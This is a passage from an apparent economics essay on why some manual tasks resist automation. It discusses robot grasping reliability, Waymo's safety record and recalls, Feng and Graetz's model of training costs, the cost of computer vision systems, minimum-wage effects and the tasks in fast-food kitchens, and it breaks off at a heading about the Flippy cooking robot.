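Suppose a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure. Sixteen failures would take 32 minutes, so one worker could look after about 15 robots at 99 percent reliability, or 150 at 99.9 percent. Some failures take much longer to fix, for example when a robot drops a jar of sauce onto the goods below.

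A robot that notices a failed grasp can try again. If second attempts also worked 99 percent of the time, only one grasp in 10,000 would need a person. But an object that slips once is likely to slip again for the same reason, and trying again doesn't help if a glass has broken.

Short tests cannot establish this kind of reliability. A robot that succeeds on 86 percent of grasps will complete 20 in a row about once in every 20 tries, which is often enough to film a flawless run. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.9 percent of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 grasps without a failure, which takes 15 hours at 200 grasps an hour.

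### A more capable machine or a controlled environment

Engineers can automate a difficult physical task by building a more capable machine or by turning the workplace into a controlled environment. Autor illustrated the difference in 2014 with car windshields. Factory robots install windshields on new cars as the cars move along the assembly line. Replacing a broken windshield is a job for a technician, who has to remove the broken glass, prepare the frame and fit the new windshield. This demands far more adaptability than robots had at the time.

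Cars depend on a controlled environment because they need smooth, hard surfaces, which are rare in nature. Americans have covered about 43,000 square miles of the lower 48 states, an area roughly the size of Ohio, with roads, parking lots and similar surfaces.

Engineers have automated some warehouse work without solving the problem of grasping. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, built low motorized robots that drive under a rack of shelves, lift it slightly and carry it somewhere else. The robots only move these uniform racks, so they never have to recognize or grip the goods. People still take the items off the shelves. Packaging has also changed to suit machines. Brooks notes that soft shipping packages and suction cups have developed together, and that suction is now the fastest way to pick up such a package.

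Twelve computer scientists drew the same distinction in July 2022, when the OECD asked them whether machines could do 13 tasks from vocational exams. According to the OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, they rated machines lower on physical work, especially work that needs dexterity, than on language and reasoning, and considered tasks in structured, rule-based settings easiest to automate. Their average confidence that a machine could do the task was 35 percent for a manicure and 19 percent for a chemical wave, in which a hairdresser winds a client's hair around rods. The ratings are more than four years old, and the experts found some task descriptions vague, so the order of the tasks is more informative than the percentages.

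Rebuilding a workplace as a controlled environment for robots is practical only where a firm controls the space and repeats the same work often enough to recover the cost. A technician who replaces windshields in customers' driveways meets neither condition. Makers of humanoid robots hope to avoid rebuilding by making machines shaped roughly like people, which would fit into workplaces as they are.

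### Robots in tests and at work

Evidence about robots is easy to misread because companies describe demonstrations, pilots and paid continuous use all as progress. In a demonstration, the company chooses the task and the conditions. In a pilot, a customer tries the robot on real work for a limited time, often with the maker's engineers nearby. In paid continuous use, a customer relies on the robot day after day, and rare failures and repair costs become apparent.

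A general-purpose robot control model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, so engineers don't have to program each task separately. Most of the published evidence on these models comes from their developers' own tests. The table lists two such results alongside reports of humanoid robots at work from Flanders-China's *Humanoid robots ready to take on real-world tasks*, which summarizes reporting by the newspaper China Daily.

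| Robot or model | Work | Reported result | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence's model | Household challenges, such as washing a greasy pan | 52% of attempts succeeded, on average | Developer's test |
| Dyna-2 | 14 physical tasks | Average score of 53% | Developer's test |
| Robotera's humanoids | Handling parcels for China Post and SF Holding | Up to 1,200 parcels an hour | More than 10 logistics centres |
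| Galbot's shop robots | Fetching and serving coffee | 18 seconds a cup, down from 46 | Shops in Beijing |
| Galbot S1 | Carrying loads of up to 50 kg | Runs continuously by swapping batteries | Production lines at CATL and BAIC |

Physical Intelligence's 52 percent success rate is for whole tasks, each with many steps. If a task has 20 steps and the robot completes each one 97 percent of the time, it finishes the task about 54 percent of the time. The model may therefore be fairly good at individual movements and still fail at nearly half of its tasks. The rate for whole tasks matters more to a firm, because the firm can't use a half-washed pan.

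The Chinese robots do a narrower range of work, some of which brings in money. Galbot's robots serve customers without human help in small capsule-shaped shops. The robots look general-purpose, but the shops are controlled environments because the company can decide where every cup and bottle goes. The time fell from 46 seconds to 18 in less than a year.

Robotera's founder says its robots are approaching human productivity in some logistics centres. At the top reported speed, a robot handles a parcel every three seconds, or 9,600 in an eight-hour shift. It would fail on 96 of those parcels with a 99 percent success rate, and on about 10 with a 99.9 percent rate. Flanders-China does not report how often any of these robots fail or how often people at the logistics centres or factories have to help them. Most of the figures come from the companies.

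The number of robots sold is also a doubtful measure of whether they pay for themselves. Chinese state bodies aim to have more than 10,000 humanoids in use and at least 100 high-value applications by the end of 2026. Robotera reports orders in the thousands this year, but some customers may be buying because the government wants them to.

Walking humanoids also need their own controlled work areas for now, because they balance using powerful motors and a fall can swing a metal leg into anyone nearby. Doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass by about eight, so a full-sized robot can be dangerous even if a small version seems harmless. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot. In a comment on his essay, someone writing for the humanoid maker Agility Robotics replied that factories already keep industrial robots in separate work areas, and called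 two years a conservative estimate for a humanoid that could safely work outside them.

### Will more data solve the dexterity problem?

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that investors are putting billions of dollars into humanoid robots. Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks much of this money will be wasted. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people and more cheaply "within decades". His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, so he has an interest in the outcome.

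Brooks mainly criticizes a plan, which he attributes to Figure and Tesla, to teach robots dexterity from video of people using their hands. Supporters expect it to work because machine learning has already transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. Brooks replies that in those cases engineers already knew how to record the right information. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs, and people had long used writing to convey language to distant readers. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back, so a video of a hand leaves out much of the information the hand relies on.

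He also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Most training teaches a robot to choose its next movement from what its sensors detect at that moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan with several stages and adjust it by touch as they go.

One reader of the essay objected that its argument resembled an older claim that machines could never master language from text alone, because words refer to things outside the text. Language models became very capable anyway, so the reader suggested that enough video might make robots skilled with their hands. The reader acknowledged that movement data is scarce and added that mistakes in the physical world are less forgivable.

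Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that she moves very differently from other people and could not do many factory tasks, such as finding a part by feel in a space she can't see into. A third reader suggested that robots could replace touch with other sensors, including infrared and ultrasound. Brooks did not dispute this, and said he objected to relying on ordinary colour cameras alone. The disagreement is therefore much narrower than the title of his essay suggests.

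Some researchers are already collecting more than video. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has attached a touch-sensing robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's hand. The wearer moves the robot's fingers by moving their own and feels some of the forces at its joints, so the recordings include both movement and contact.

The Dyna-2 experiment suggests that both sides are partly right, since more human video helped, but slowly. If each tenfold increase in video continued to add 11 points, going from 53 to 99 percent would take around 15 billion hours of video, which is about as many hours as 7.5 million people work in a year. Better learning methods or sensors could change the trend, so this figure illustrates the scale and is not a forecast. Still, it suggests that video alone would be an inefficient way to reach the reliability a warehouse needs.

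Brooks predicts that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. The Chinese deployments are already some evidence against that forecast, although their profits are unknown. Brooks also expects people to keep calling robots "humanoid" even when they have wheels and simple two-fingered grippers. If they do, the number of humanoids at work will be a poor measure of progress in dexterity.

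### Driving and Waymo's safety record

Autor, Levy and Murnane listed truck driving as non-routine manual work, which they expected computers to affect little. Driving is now the best test of that expectation, because machines do it for paying passengers on a large scale. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

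Driving avoids the hardest part of handling objects, since a car should touch nothing but the road. Its sensors can detect most of what matters from a distance. Roads are also partly controlled, with lanes, signs and traffic lights. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's safety data come from urban roads mapped in advance. The success of driverless cars is therefore weak evidence that robots will soon pack groceries, even though the two-axis model puts both kinds of work in the same cell.

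The crash rates below are from Waymo and cover its driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes that caused an injury, while human drivers would have had more than 1,000. Crashes between vehicles at intersections accounted for the largest part of the difference, with 15 causing an injury instead of an expected 404. The percentage reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, and careful driving can do little to prevent being hit from behind.

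Waymo made this comparison itself, but used public crash reports that other researchers can check. It raised the human injury rate to account for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about three-quarters.

An independent estimate from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the general finding. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and excludes incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers overall and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

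Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its vehicles and software, so results from older miles may not apply to the cars now on the road. He also objects to calling them autonomous, because remote staff can help a car in difficulty. Even so, cars that carry passengers for millions of miles with nobody at the wheel have taken over most of a taxi driver's driving. The 2003 model was wrong about this task, although it correctly assumed that nobody could write down all the rules.

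### Freeways and rare events

The human crash rates in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways, where its cars have had their most conspicuous trouble. Engineers expected freeways to be easier than city streets because they have no pedestrians or traffic lights. In Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026), experts wonder why freeways now seem to be the hardest roads.

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, and on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, according to Neowin. Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled the software. The recall covered up to 3,871 driving systems, according to a notice from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). Freeway rides began to return in late July.

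The problem came back in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In a separate incident, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get around police who were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and the company then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. It also recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. By the end of November it had not finished a remedy for closed lanes, so the cars are staying off freeways for now.

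These incidents were rare. Waymo was providing half a million rides a week, so 11 incidents in 40 days is about one for every 260,000 rides. The rate for freeway rides must have been higher, because many trips never reached a freeway and Waymo used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). None of the incidents caused a collision or an injury. But California's regulator acted because construction crews were working in the closed areas, and crash statistics don't capture this kind of danger until somebody gets hurt.

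Waymo's fleet is so large that something that happens once in a million rides will happen to it about every two weeks. Its cars also run closely related software, so the next car can mishandle a situation that one car handles badly. If a human driver misreads a row of cones, the driver behind may still read it correctly, but seven Waymo cars went through the cones on the same day.

Other recalls are similar. NHTSA (2026) lists up to 3,791 systems that could drive into standing water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the school-bus violations now under investigation happened after the update. In another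 case, a car was following a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and there was then a collision. Waymo completed an update for that problem on November 6.

In each of these cases, people have temporarily changed the usual rules of the road, or the road itself has changed. A freeway is a controlled environment until a crew closes a lane. Regulators have responded partly by restoring control. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and not enter. The cars then don't have to interpret an unfamiliar scene, provided officials declare the zone in time.

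Trucks, the example in the 2003 grid, are further behind. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports that Aurora has had self-driving trucks on Texas roads since 2025. California approved rules for heavy driverless vehicles in April 2026. The rules require 500,000 miles in each phase of testing, compared with 50,000 for light vehicles (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A problem that arises once in a million miles on average has about a 39 percent chance of appearing in 500,000 miles and a 5 percent chance in 50,000. A truck could therefore complete a phase of testing without encountering the kind of lane closure that led Waymo to stop using freeways.

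## Why do firms leave some simple tasks to cheap labour?

Before automating a task, a firm has to work out whether a machine would cost less than the people who already do it. The two-axis model takes as given which tasks machines can do. Feng and Graetz instead assume that a machine could in principle do any task at some price, and that firms keep people wherever people are cheaper. A task can therefore be easy to automate but not worth automating, which is how they explain why people still cook fast food.

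### The cost of a machine and the cost of a worker

In the model, a worker with learning ability s spends a share σ/s of working life training for a training-intensive task of complexity σ, but needs no training for an innate-ability task. Similarly, a firm that automates either kind of task gives up a share σ/s<sub>K</sub> of the capital it rents to pay for the machine's design. Feng and Graetz call s<sub>K</sub> machine skill, and it rises as design gets cheaper.

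| Who does the task | Output per unit hired | Cost per unit of output |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, either type of task | 1 − σ/s<sub>K</sub> | r / (1 − σ/s<sub>K</sub>) |
| Worker, training-intensive task | 1 − σ/s | w / (1 − σ/s) |
| Worker, innate-ability task | 1 | w |

Here r is the rent for a unit of capital and w is the wage. The full model also multiplies each output by a base productivity, which is 1 in the table for both machines and workers.

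To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose the wage is 12, the rent is 9, machine skill is 0.8 and the worker's learning ability is 1.

| Complexity (σ) | Machine | Worker, innate-ability task | Worker, training-intensive task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.3 | 12 | 13.3 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 18 | 12 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 12 | 30 |

At a complexity of 0.4, each unit costs 18 to produce by machine, 20 with a trained worker and 12 with an untrained one. The firm therefore automates the training-intensive task and leaves the innate-ability task to people, although the two are equally hard for an engineer to automate. The firm automates innate-ability tasks up to a complexity of 0.2 and training-intensive tasks up to 0.5.

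If two tasks are equally complex, firms automate the one that needs more training. Complexity raises the cost of using a machine for either task, but it raises the cost of using a worker only if the task requires training. Firms may also automate a task that people learn more efficiently than machines do. For example, a machine might lose half its output to design while a worker loses only 40 percent to training, but the firm still uses the machine because capital is cheaper to rent than labour is to hire.

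Suppose that design gets cheaper and machine skill rises from 0.8 to 0.9, while the wage and the rent stay the same. The limit for training-intensive tasks rises from 0.5 to about 0.69, but the limit for innate-ability tasks rises only from 0.2 to 0.225, so better technology affects trained workers first.

Automation would also change wages and rents. In the full model, some displaced workers move up to more complex training-intensive tasks and others move down to innate-ability tasks, which produces job polarization. Those who move down compete with the people already there and keep their pay lower than it would otherwise have been. Feng and Graetz can therefore prove that the limit for training-intensive tasks rises, but not that the limit for innate-ability tasks does. If enough displaced workers look for kitchen jobs, a firm may have less reason to buy a cooking machine than before.

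### Examples that machines have since reached

In the 2015 draft, Feng and Graetz sorted some familiar tasks by type and complexity.

| | Low complexity | Medium complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate-ability | Crushing rocks, preparing fast food | Customer reception, driving a car | Childcare, planning events |
| Training-intensive | Bookkeeping, weaving | Pre-trial legal research, trading stocks | Arguing a legal case, designing fashion |

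Fast food is the exception in the first column, since machines already crush rocks, weave cloth and keep accounts. Feng and Graetz support their explanation by pointing to factories, which have automated assembly tasks that are arguably more complex than cooking a burger but take longer to learn. This comparison matters because nobody has measured σ directly. Without the comparison, anyone could explain a surviving job by saying it is slightly too complex to be worth automating at its wage.

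Machines also do some of the work in the other two columns. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers, and software does much legal research and stock trading. Language models answer customers' questions, help plan events and draft legal arguments, and image generators produce clothing designs. In most of these cases the machine does only part of the work, and a lawyer, for example, still has to appear in court.

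Feng and Graetz expected complex, training-intensive tasks to be safe from automation at first, but less so as design costs fell. They predicted that machines would displace increasingly skilled workers while low-skill jobs kept growing. Drafting a legal argument has indeed proved easier to automate than looking after a toddler, but this doesn't establish that training was the reason. Feng and Graetz put the two tasks in the same column because they judged them similarly complex. Moravec would have said that childcare was far more complex all along, and if so, training costs aren't needed to explain the difference.

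The table also has two axes, but they are better chosen. One affects what a machine costs and the other affects what a worker costs, and a firm compares those two costs whether the work is cognitive or manual. Engineering progress changes what machines can do but doesn't move tasks within the table, so driving doesn't need to be reclassified when cars can drive themselves.

Feng and Graetz acknowledge two simplifications in the model. Training is either irrelevant or fully necessary, and firms cannot make a task less complex by moving it to a controlled environment. They also tried a version in which a firm pays once for a machine's design, however much it then produces, and found the same pattern in numerical simulations.

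### American training requirements from 1971 to 2007

If firms automate training-intensive tasks of moderate complexity first, employment should move away from jobs that take a moderate time to learn. Feng and Graetz tested this using specific vocational preparation, a rating of training time in both the DOT and O*NET. The rating includes vocational courses but not general schooling.

Between 1971 and 2007, the employment shares of occupations with intermediate training requirements fell relative to those of occupations requiring less or more training. On average, training requirements also fell most in the occupations that started in the middle. This fits the idea that machines took over the hardest-to-learn tasks in those occupations.

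If an occupation's training requirement halved, its total working hours were about 20 percent lower by 2007, and its wages about 5 percent lower, than they would otherwise have been. These figures are averages across very different jobs, calculated from the estimated relationships between percentage changes in training requirements, hours and wages. In the published version of the study, Feng and Graetz make the broader claim that training requirements and a measure of engineering complexity together account for much of American job polarization from 1980 to 2008.

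The ratings for single occupations are less convincing.

| Occupation | Training in 1971 (years) | Training in 2007 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiters | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Carpenters | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Air traffic controllers | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Insurance adjusters | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Geologists | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Pharmacists | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| Lawyers | 7.2 | 7.5 |

Insurance adjusters are a plausible case, since computers can do many of their calculations. Carpenters are not, because they have nearly six years' worth of skill that machines have not taken over.

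The training scale is part of the problem. O*NET sorts occupations into five training bands, and Feng and Graetz gave each band a single value: 1.5 months, 7.5 months, 1.5 years, 3 years or 7.5 years. An occupation that moves from the top band to the next therefore appears to lose 4.5 years of training, as happened with geologists. The general pattern may hold despite such errors, because it is based on hundreds of occupations, but the largest individual changes are poor evidence of automation.

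Rising education does not explain the pattern, because average years of schooling went up in almost every occupation, including the many that came to require less training.

### How automation creates jobs that need little training

A job usually combines tasks that require training with tasks that rely on innate ability. A job might have one of each, both with a complexity of 0.4. At the prices in the example above, the firm buys a machine for the first task, because the machine costs 18 and labour costs 20. It keeps a person for the second, because labour costs 12 and the machine costs 18. The firm still employs someone to do the job, but that person no longer needs training.

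Online retailers' warehouses changed in this way when software took over deciding where to store goods and left the walking and lifting to people. Someone who saw only the present job might conclude that warehouse work has always been simple and that automation has not affected it.

London taxis are a similar case. Black-cab drivers have to memorize about 25,000 streets, which usually takes three or four years. Satellite navigation finds a route in seconds, so a minicab driver with a phone can offer much the same service after far less preparation. Black-cab drivers still learn the streets because their licence requires it. Engineers automated route-finding, which people found hard to learn, years before steering, which was much harder to engineer. Companies such as Waymo are now automating steering as well.

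Automation that makes a job easy to learn can protect the remaining tasks from further automation. Once nearly anyone can do the work, pay tends to stay low, so a machine for those tasks has to be even cheaper. The job's short training time is partly a result of past automation, and an engineer can infer very little from it about how hard the remaining tasks will be to automate.

### When one firm is too small to pay for the system

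Feng and Graetz's main model sets no minimum scale for automation, so a firm that needs half as much output pays half as much for its machines. In practice, automation often has a large initial cost, which a small firm cannot spread over enough work.

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates this cost for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In one example, a bakery's bakers check by eye that ingredients have not spoiled. O*NET data imply that checking food quality makes up about 6 percent of a baker's duties. If the bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 each, the check costs it about $14,400 a year (0.06 × 5 × $48,000).

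Their standard system cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, before any spending on data or computing. A bare-bones system, which assumed free data and free computing, cost $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain. Maintenance alone would cost the bakery more than eight times what the bare-bones system could save.

Svanberg and colleagues call the break-even point the minimum viable scale. Over five years, at their 5 percent discount rate, the bare-bones system costs about $723,000, and each baker's share of the checking is worth about $13,000. A firm would therefore need around 55 bakers to break even, or about 220 with the standard system. An industrial bakery might employ that many, but a high-street shop doing the same task can't.

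Svanberg and colleagues then applied this reasoning to 414 visual tasks across American businesses outside farming. They found that 36 percent of jobs included at least one task that computer vision could do, but only 8 percent included one that was worth automating. Automation would have been worthwhile for 23 percent of the visual work, measured by pay. With the bare-bones system, the share rose to 49 percent. About half the work was still not worth automating because it was too scattered among small firms and small parts of jobs.

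Accuracy is expensive too. In the formula they used, halving a system's error rate takes roughly 320 times as many training examples. A firm may therefore prefer a cheap system that handles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a person. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) included this option in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a follow-up by much of the same team. They estimate that individual firms could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for visual tasks, and that most of the saving would come from partial automation. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 23 percent, because the two studies calculate costs and savings differently.

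Both estimates rise sharply if many firms share one system. The 2024 study is most out of date on this point, because its main results assume that each firm would pay to adapt and run its own system. General-purpose models that accept images now spread development costs over a vast number of users, and a baker with a phone can ask one whether a bag of flour looks mouldy. Somebody still has to open the bag, take the picture and throw out the flour, and these physical steps account for most of the expense once the judgement costs almost nothing.

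### Robots get cheaper more slowly than software

The cost of automating those physical steps has fallen much more slowly than the cost of using AI. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) report that the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. The inflation-adjusted price of the average industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, which means it halved roughly every 13 years, and the decline has been slowing.

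The robot prices come from the investment firm ARK, which published them in 2021, so its figures for the last few years of the series are projections. Price is also a poor measure of what a robot can do. Better software could make a $20,000 robot useful for many more tasks without changing its price. The cost of doing a task would then fall faster than the price of the machine.

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, divide production into a physical part, P, and an intelligence part, I, which covers everything that people or machines can do remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, because someone has to be there, however much thought they take. Total output is

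Y = [τP<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − τ)I<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

where τ is the weight of the physical part and ρ says how easily one part can replace the other. When ρ is negative, each part needs the other. Suppose that ρ is −1, τ is one half, and both parts start at 1, so that output is also 1. Ten times as much intelligence raises output to about 1.8, and no amount of it can raise output to more than 2. A restaurant can plan its menus and purchases perfectly and still serve only as many meals as its kitchen can cook.

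In the model, workers move into physical jobs as AI takes over work that can be done remotely. Wages may rise at first, because cheap AI makes physical work more productive, and later fall as more people compete for that work. Combined with Feng and Graetz's model, this suggests AI could delay the automation of kitchens and warehouses by making people cheaper to hire there.

A reader of *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, a shorter version of Kording and Marinescu's argument, objected that AI could also speed up physical work by designing better robots and better ways of making them. Kording and Marinescu's model doesn't rule this out, but it assumes that physical capital grows slowly. Its value for ρ comes from research on labour and capital in manufacturing, since nobody has measured how easily intelligence can replace physical work across the economy. The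 slow fall in robot prices has been observed, but the model's ceiling on output depends on this manufacturing estimate.

Firms might still hire people for some work if their labour were cheap enough, even if machines could do everything. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) imagines an economy in which computers and the machines they control can do any useful work, given enough computing power. That power is still limited, so using it for one task leaves less for others. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes $20 worth of computing and that person will work for $15, the computing is better used elsewhere.

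Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and argues that all such tasks will eventually be automated. He calls the other tasks supplementary, and people may keep some of them. His examples of bottlenecks include feeding people and delivering goods, while his supplementary tasks include hospitality, so a restaurant cook's work could belong in either group. In this model, people keep a supplementary task because their pay is low, which limits what they can earn. If the person in the example asked for $25, the computer would take over. Restrepo's theory is about the distant future and has no data behind it yet.

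### Richer and poorer countries

If cheap labour holds back automation, firms should automate less where wages are low. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) compares the same 18,797 O*NET tasks across 124 economies. It uses a language model to judge whether existing technology could feasibly take over a significant part of each task under the conditions in each economy. These judgements produce an exposure index that varies by country.

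The share of tasks exposed to automation ranges from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. In low-income economies, 43.2 percent of the tasks were exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7 percent in high-income economies. Physical automation makes up about 25 percent of the exposed work in rich countries and roughly 5 percent in poor ones.

A language model might just be repeating that poor countries automate less, so Garg and colleagues checked the scores against surveys of the technology firms actually use. Their country-specific scores predicted the sophistication of firms' technology better than fixed industry scores did in 11 of 12 countries, and adding them improved predictions of AI use in 19 of 23.

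The scores are evidence that the same task can be worth automating in one country and not in another, but they don't isolate the effect of wages. China has the highest share although its wages are well below American ones. Poor countries also tend to lack machinery, reliable internet connections and digital records, which makes automation harder at any wage. A better test would vary the cost of labour while keeping the technology the same.

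### What happens when the minimum wage rises

A higher minimum wage comes close to that test, and Feng and Graetz ended their 2015 draft by calling for research on it. In the worked example, raising the wage from 12 to 15 moves the limit for innate-ability tasks from 0.2 to 0.32. A task with a complexity of 0.3, which costs 14.4 by machine, becomes worth automating. A task with a complexity of 0.5 costs 24 by machine, so the wage would have to double from 12 before a firm replaced the worker. The theory therefore predicts that minimum wages will speed up automation, but only of tasks that machines can already do for little more than the old wage.

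Most of the evidence suggests that firms automate more simple tasks when low-skilled labour becomes more expensive. In *People Versus Machines*, Lordan and Neumark used American data from 1980 to 2015 and found that a higher minimum wage reduced the share of automatable jobs among low-skilled workers. It also made workers in those jobs more likely to lose them or move to worse ones. Older low-skilled workers in manufacturing were among the worst affected, while higher-skilled workers seemed to gain some opportunities.

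The average effect was small. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reports that a $1 increase in the minimum wage lowered the share by 0.43 percentage points. If the effect stayed the same for larger increases, going from $7.25 to $15 an hour would lower it by a little over 3 points. Newsday's *Will higher wages lead more people to be replaced by robots* adds that some of the job losses may only mean that people in routine, low-paid jobs change employers more often when minimum wages are high. Lordan and Neumark observed what happened to workers but did not observe what machines their employers bought.

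In a newer working paper described by Fortune (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that increases in the minimum wage made American factories adopt industrial robots faster. This is closer to what the theory predicts, since the employer replaces labour with capital. But factories are controlled environments with a long history of automation, so the finding is weaker evidence about restaurants or nightclubs.

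Nain and Wang, in *The Minimum Wage and Labor-Saving Innovation* (2025), compared industries by how easily machines could do their tasks. In industries with easily automated tasks, a 10 percent increase in automation patents was associated with a fall of 1.2 percentage points in lower-skilled workers' share of wages. In the other industries, they found no significant relationship. Some other factor could be affecting both patents and pay. These results are taken from a summary by the Cato Institute, which opposes minimum wages.

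Even so, Feng and Graetz's model would predict this difference between the two groups of industries. When wages rise, a restaurant may buy a machine that already works but was slightly too expensive before. A nightclub owner is much less likely to replace a bouncer, because no one sells a machine that can separate two people in a crowd.

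## Why has fast-food cooking been hard to automate?

Feng and Graetz predicted that restaurants would keep their cooks because people who need little training are cheaper than machines. Several companies have since put cooking robots into working kitchens, so the prediction can now be tested. The robots can fry food and fill bowls, but a robot that only fries probably saves too little labour to pay for itself in most restaurants. Restaurants still need people to wrap, restock and clean, because these tasks are hard for machines, and the same people can also fry.

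### The tasks in a shift

O*NET OnLine's *Cooks, Fast Food* lists 20 tasks and scores the importance of each out of 100. Cooking food to a customer's order scores highest, at 94, followed by keeping the work area safe and sanitary (93), cleaning surfaces and utensils (92), and operating grills and fryers (91). The scores don't measure time, but a machine that did all the cooking would still leave a lot of the job undone.

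| Task | Importance | What machines commonly do | What people usually still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and sanitation | 92–93 | Wash utensils | Scrape, wipe, mop and load the dishwasher |
| Taking orders and payment | 91 | Take orders by kiosk or app | Help customers and correct mistakes |
| Operating grills and fryers | 91 | Control temperature and time | Load, lift and empty |
| Making sandwiches, pizzas and tacos | 90 | Very little | Stack, spread and fold |
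| Washing and cutting ingredients | 88 | Slice | Unpack, trim and check |
| Stocking workstations | 86 | Forecast what the kitchen will need | Open boxes, carry and refill |
| Cooking and packaging batches | 84 | Keep food warm | Wrap and bag |
| Taking out garbage | 73 | Nothing | All of it |

Restaurants mechanized much of the cooking long before anyone tried robots. A fryer keeps its oil at a set temperature, and a timer signals when to lift the basket. The worker mainly moves food from one machine to the next.

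Lifting a fry basket suits a robot because the basket has a rigid handle and hangs in the same place every time, and it doesn't matter if a few fries fall out. Wrapping a burger is much harder, because the robot has to fold thin paper around a stack of soft parts that slide over each other. Cleaning is harder still, since grease and crumbs can end up almost anywhere.

O*NET has no separate entry for handling exceptions, although they interrupt most of the other tasks. For example, a customer may want the sauce on the side, a bag may split, or a delivery may arrive during the lunch rush. O*NET also doesn't list moving between stations, which is how a small crew copes with changes in demand. One person may only fry at noon. At three o'clock the same person may fry a basket, take an order while it cooks, and then refill the cups, whereas a robot arm fixed above the fryer is idle when there are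 no orders for fries.

Fast-food cooks report little automation. In O*NET's survey, 25 percent described their job as not at all automated, 38 percent as slightly automated and 29 percent as moderately automated.

### Kiosks and voice ordering

Restaurants have automated order-taking much faster than cooking. Cansler (2026) reports in *Shake Shack redraws digital line around kiosks* that most orders inside the burger chain's restaurants now come through kiosks. Kiosks, the app and the website together brought in 58.9 percent of the chain's sales in the third quarter of 2026.

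A kiosk works well partly because it doesn't have to understand speech, which is the difficult part of taking an order. Customers choose from a fixed menu on a touchscreen, doing the data entry that the restaurant used to pay a cashier to do.

Drive-throughs are harder to automate because a voice system has to handle engine noise, several people talking at once and customers who change their minds. In 2024, McDonald's ended a test of IBM's voice-ordering system in more than 100 restaurants. Speech and language software has improved a great deal since then, so that test is weak evidence about current systems. Even a perfect system may not eliminate a whole job if the person taking orders also takes payment and hands over the food.

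### Flippy at the fry station

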